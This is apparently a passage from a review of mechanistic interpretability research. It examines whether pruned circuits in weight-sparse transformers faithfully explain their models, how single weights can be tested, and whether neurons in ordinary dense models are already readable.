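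The most worrying test was of generalisation. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun had to match the gender of the first name. The search used only pairs of names with opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it must usually have been using the first name. But when the replicator ran the search 100 times, many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss were almost always wrong on those prompts. The search had often found circuits that used the second name, which was not the rule the model had learned.

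Part of the trouble may come from normalisation, which divides the activity by its overall size. Suppose ten nodes each push the right answer up by 0.1, and the overall size is 10. Their combined push after normalisation is 0.1. If pruning keeps only one node and the overall size falls to 0.2, the push becomes 0.5, five times the effect of all ten. Keeping the divisors from before pruning made the circuits much larger. It improved generalisation in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one, so it is not a complete fix.

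The replication set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, so it doesn't prove that the original circuits are wrong. The replicator had switched to zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. But with averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. These failures are a problem for the pruning method, but leave open whether sparse training is useful.

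### Better tests of a circuit

The replicator proposed choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The last check matters because the 16-fold difference depends on the same kind of search.

Causal scrubbing could serve as the measure. If a node supposedly doesn't matter, replacing its value with one from any other input should make no difference, and neither should swapping two values that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits don't fully pass, and found even the first requirement much harder to meet than their test with averages.

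Another researcher suggested removing random or deliberately difficult sets of nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. A search that always removes every outside node can exploit the way their effects happen to cancel. Varying the removed set keeps the search from relying on a single cancellation. The choice of sets needs limits, though, because an adversary who could pick a different set for every input could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

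*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends more generally that researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives, because many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The nonsense task is one such test. It takes little effort, and it would be sensible to run one with every circuit search.

### Why this is less of a problem for Neural Sculpting

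Neural Sculpting also removes most of a network, but Patil and colleagues set out to study the pruned and retrained network itself, and nobody claims that it shows how the original worked. The mask search is harder because its circuit must explain a model that already exists, and a circuit can perform the task very well while explaining that model badly.

Gao and colleagues' sparse training is closer to Neural Sculpting than their circuit search is, because the weights that sparse training sets to zero are missing from the finished model. The main differences are that Gao and colleagues choose the number of weights in advance, while in Neural Sculpting the number depends on accuracy, and that a removed weight can return during sparse training.

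### What does a single weight do?

Researchers can study sparse models without the circuit search by removing a single weight and seeing where the predictions change. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) did this across ordinary text or code, without choosing a task first. A language model then described the places where removing the weight had the largest effect, using short Python conditions such as "the current token is import or from".

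To test a condition, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the condition was true, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They then restored the weight only where the condition was false and called the result the inverse. A good condition has a high recovery and a low inverse. For example, suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight where the condition is true brings the loss back to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else only brings the loss down to 2.0095, the inverse is 0.05.

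The score is the lower of two values, the recovery and one minus the inverse, and is 0.9 here. A weight passed if its best condition scored at least 0.75 and was true at no more than half the positions. The stricter test in the last column required a reliably high average over ten new pieces of text.

| Model | Weights that passed on one new text | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
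| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two models from the replication make the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The method doesn't search for a circuit, so it avoids the problems with the mask search. This is probably the best evidence that sparse training itself makes a model more readable.

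But the improvement is limited. About 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still failed the strict test, although some may have functions that a short condition about nearby tokens can't describe. In the two sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. The conditions also don't explain what a weight computes, only when it matters.

The method can reveal detail that a description of a whole neuron misses. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responded to numbers. It had nine nonzero input weights, and different ones mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits.

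### Finding sparse connections in an existing model

Reading the weights of a dense model directly is harder, partly because a large weight is not always important. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer model whose weights the researchers multiplied out into direct connections between tokens, learned features and outputs. The largest connection from the token "IN" to an output made "utions" more likely, though "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. This connection could only make predictions worse, but other parts of the model usually outweighed it.

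The researchers could remove the 70% of connections with the least effect on the outputs with a loss of only 0.01. But the helpful connections that remained outnumbered the original model's parameters. Removing the useless connections helps, but the remaining model may still be too large to understand.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This adds a layer of units between the inputs and outputs, and each unit connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs.

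A full matrix between 16 inputs and 16 outputs has 256 connections. Two sparse steps can link every input to every output with only 128, using 16 units in between that each connect to four inputs and four outputs. This pattern can't reproduce every matrix exactly, so the method uses a small sample of text to find which errors would matter most in practice. A version that needs no text treats all errors as equally important.

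Yan and colleagues then rank the new units by their estimated effect on a task and keep the highest-ranked ones. They compared their method with others that learn replacement parts, but only where the replacements predicted text about equally well. Their method used less than 1% as much data as the others and generally needed fewer connections to perform equally well on a task. It also worked in Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model than anyone has trained with Gao and colleagues' method.

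In most of these tests, including the one on the largest model, they replaced only one matrix, so the circuit explains one step and the rest of the model remains dense. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors built up and they had to fine-tune the remaining weights. Choosing units by estimated effect leaves less room to create a skill the model lacks than training a mask does, but testing the method on a nonsense task would still be a useful check.

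### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

Sparse training is worth its cost only if ordinary models are hard to read, and recent work challenges that assumption. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits of ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with eight billion parameters. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb, and scored a circuit by

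faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no neurons) / (preference of the full model − preference with no neurons)

If these preferences are 3.8, 0 and 4, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should leave almost no preference. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests. Earlier researchers had found much larger circuits, partly because they measured the combined output of an MLP layer instead of the separate neurons inside it.

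These 200 neurons aren't directly comparable with the 12 nodes in the string circuit, because Arora and colleagues included only MLP neurons in their circuits and left the attention layers intact. Gao and colleagues also accounted for attention and drew every edge. But the result shows that a model can have fairly small circuits without sparse training.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many jobs that seemed unrelated turned out to be offshoots of others. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis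 and says the figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes more direct tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. When neurons were removed, simulating them from written descriptions repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could repair. The researchers add that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

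Anthropic published similar findings in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but it added "John" to the output in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

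A model can be hard to understand even if its neurons are readable, because each prediction may need too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that, under the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000, which is too many to follow by hand. The descriptions of neurons may also fail on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing them on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

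Readable neurons already have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to steer models about as well as trained methods, and to help auditors find hidden behaviours. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

These results weaken the argument that researchers need sparse training to get meaningful neurons. They weaken the argument for sparse connections less, because a neuron in an ordinary model can have a clear function and still be connected to thousands of others.

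### Are small circuits modules?

A small circuit isn't necessarily a structural module, because its parts may have many other connections. The two neurons and two attention channels in the string circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 lead outside the circuit, though some may be weak or rarely matter. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges in total.

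Sparse wiring doesn't guarantee that a network as a whole divides into modules. If every unit connected to 30 others chosen at random, it could reach up to 900 units in two steps and 27,000 in three. Each unit would be easy to inspect, but the network would have no natural boundaries between groups of units.

Some of the circuits do work in stages, as a hierarchical solution would, though a chain of steps doesn't by itself involve reuse. One circuit determines whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program created it, and a later head uses the copied name to find that place and retrieve the type. Arora and colleagues found similar stages in Llama. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, one small set of neurons represented the step from the city to its state, and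 changing such neurons altered the answer.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some nodes serve several tasks, but no one appears to have measured how much the circuits for different tasks overlap. They have released the models and circuits, and their 20 tasks give 190 pairs to compare. A good first pair would be counting brackets and telling whether the model is inside a list or a dictionary, because both tasks could use the same detector for open brackets.

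Two searches on the same task may find different circuits, so counting shared nodes wouldn't be enough. Researchers would also need to repeat each search and check whether circuits for different tasks overlap less than circuits for the same task. They could then remove the bracket detector from the full model. If the model got worse at both bracket tasks but not at string closing, the detector would be a good candidate for a reused module.
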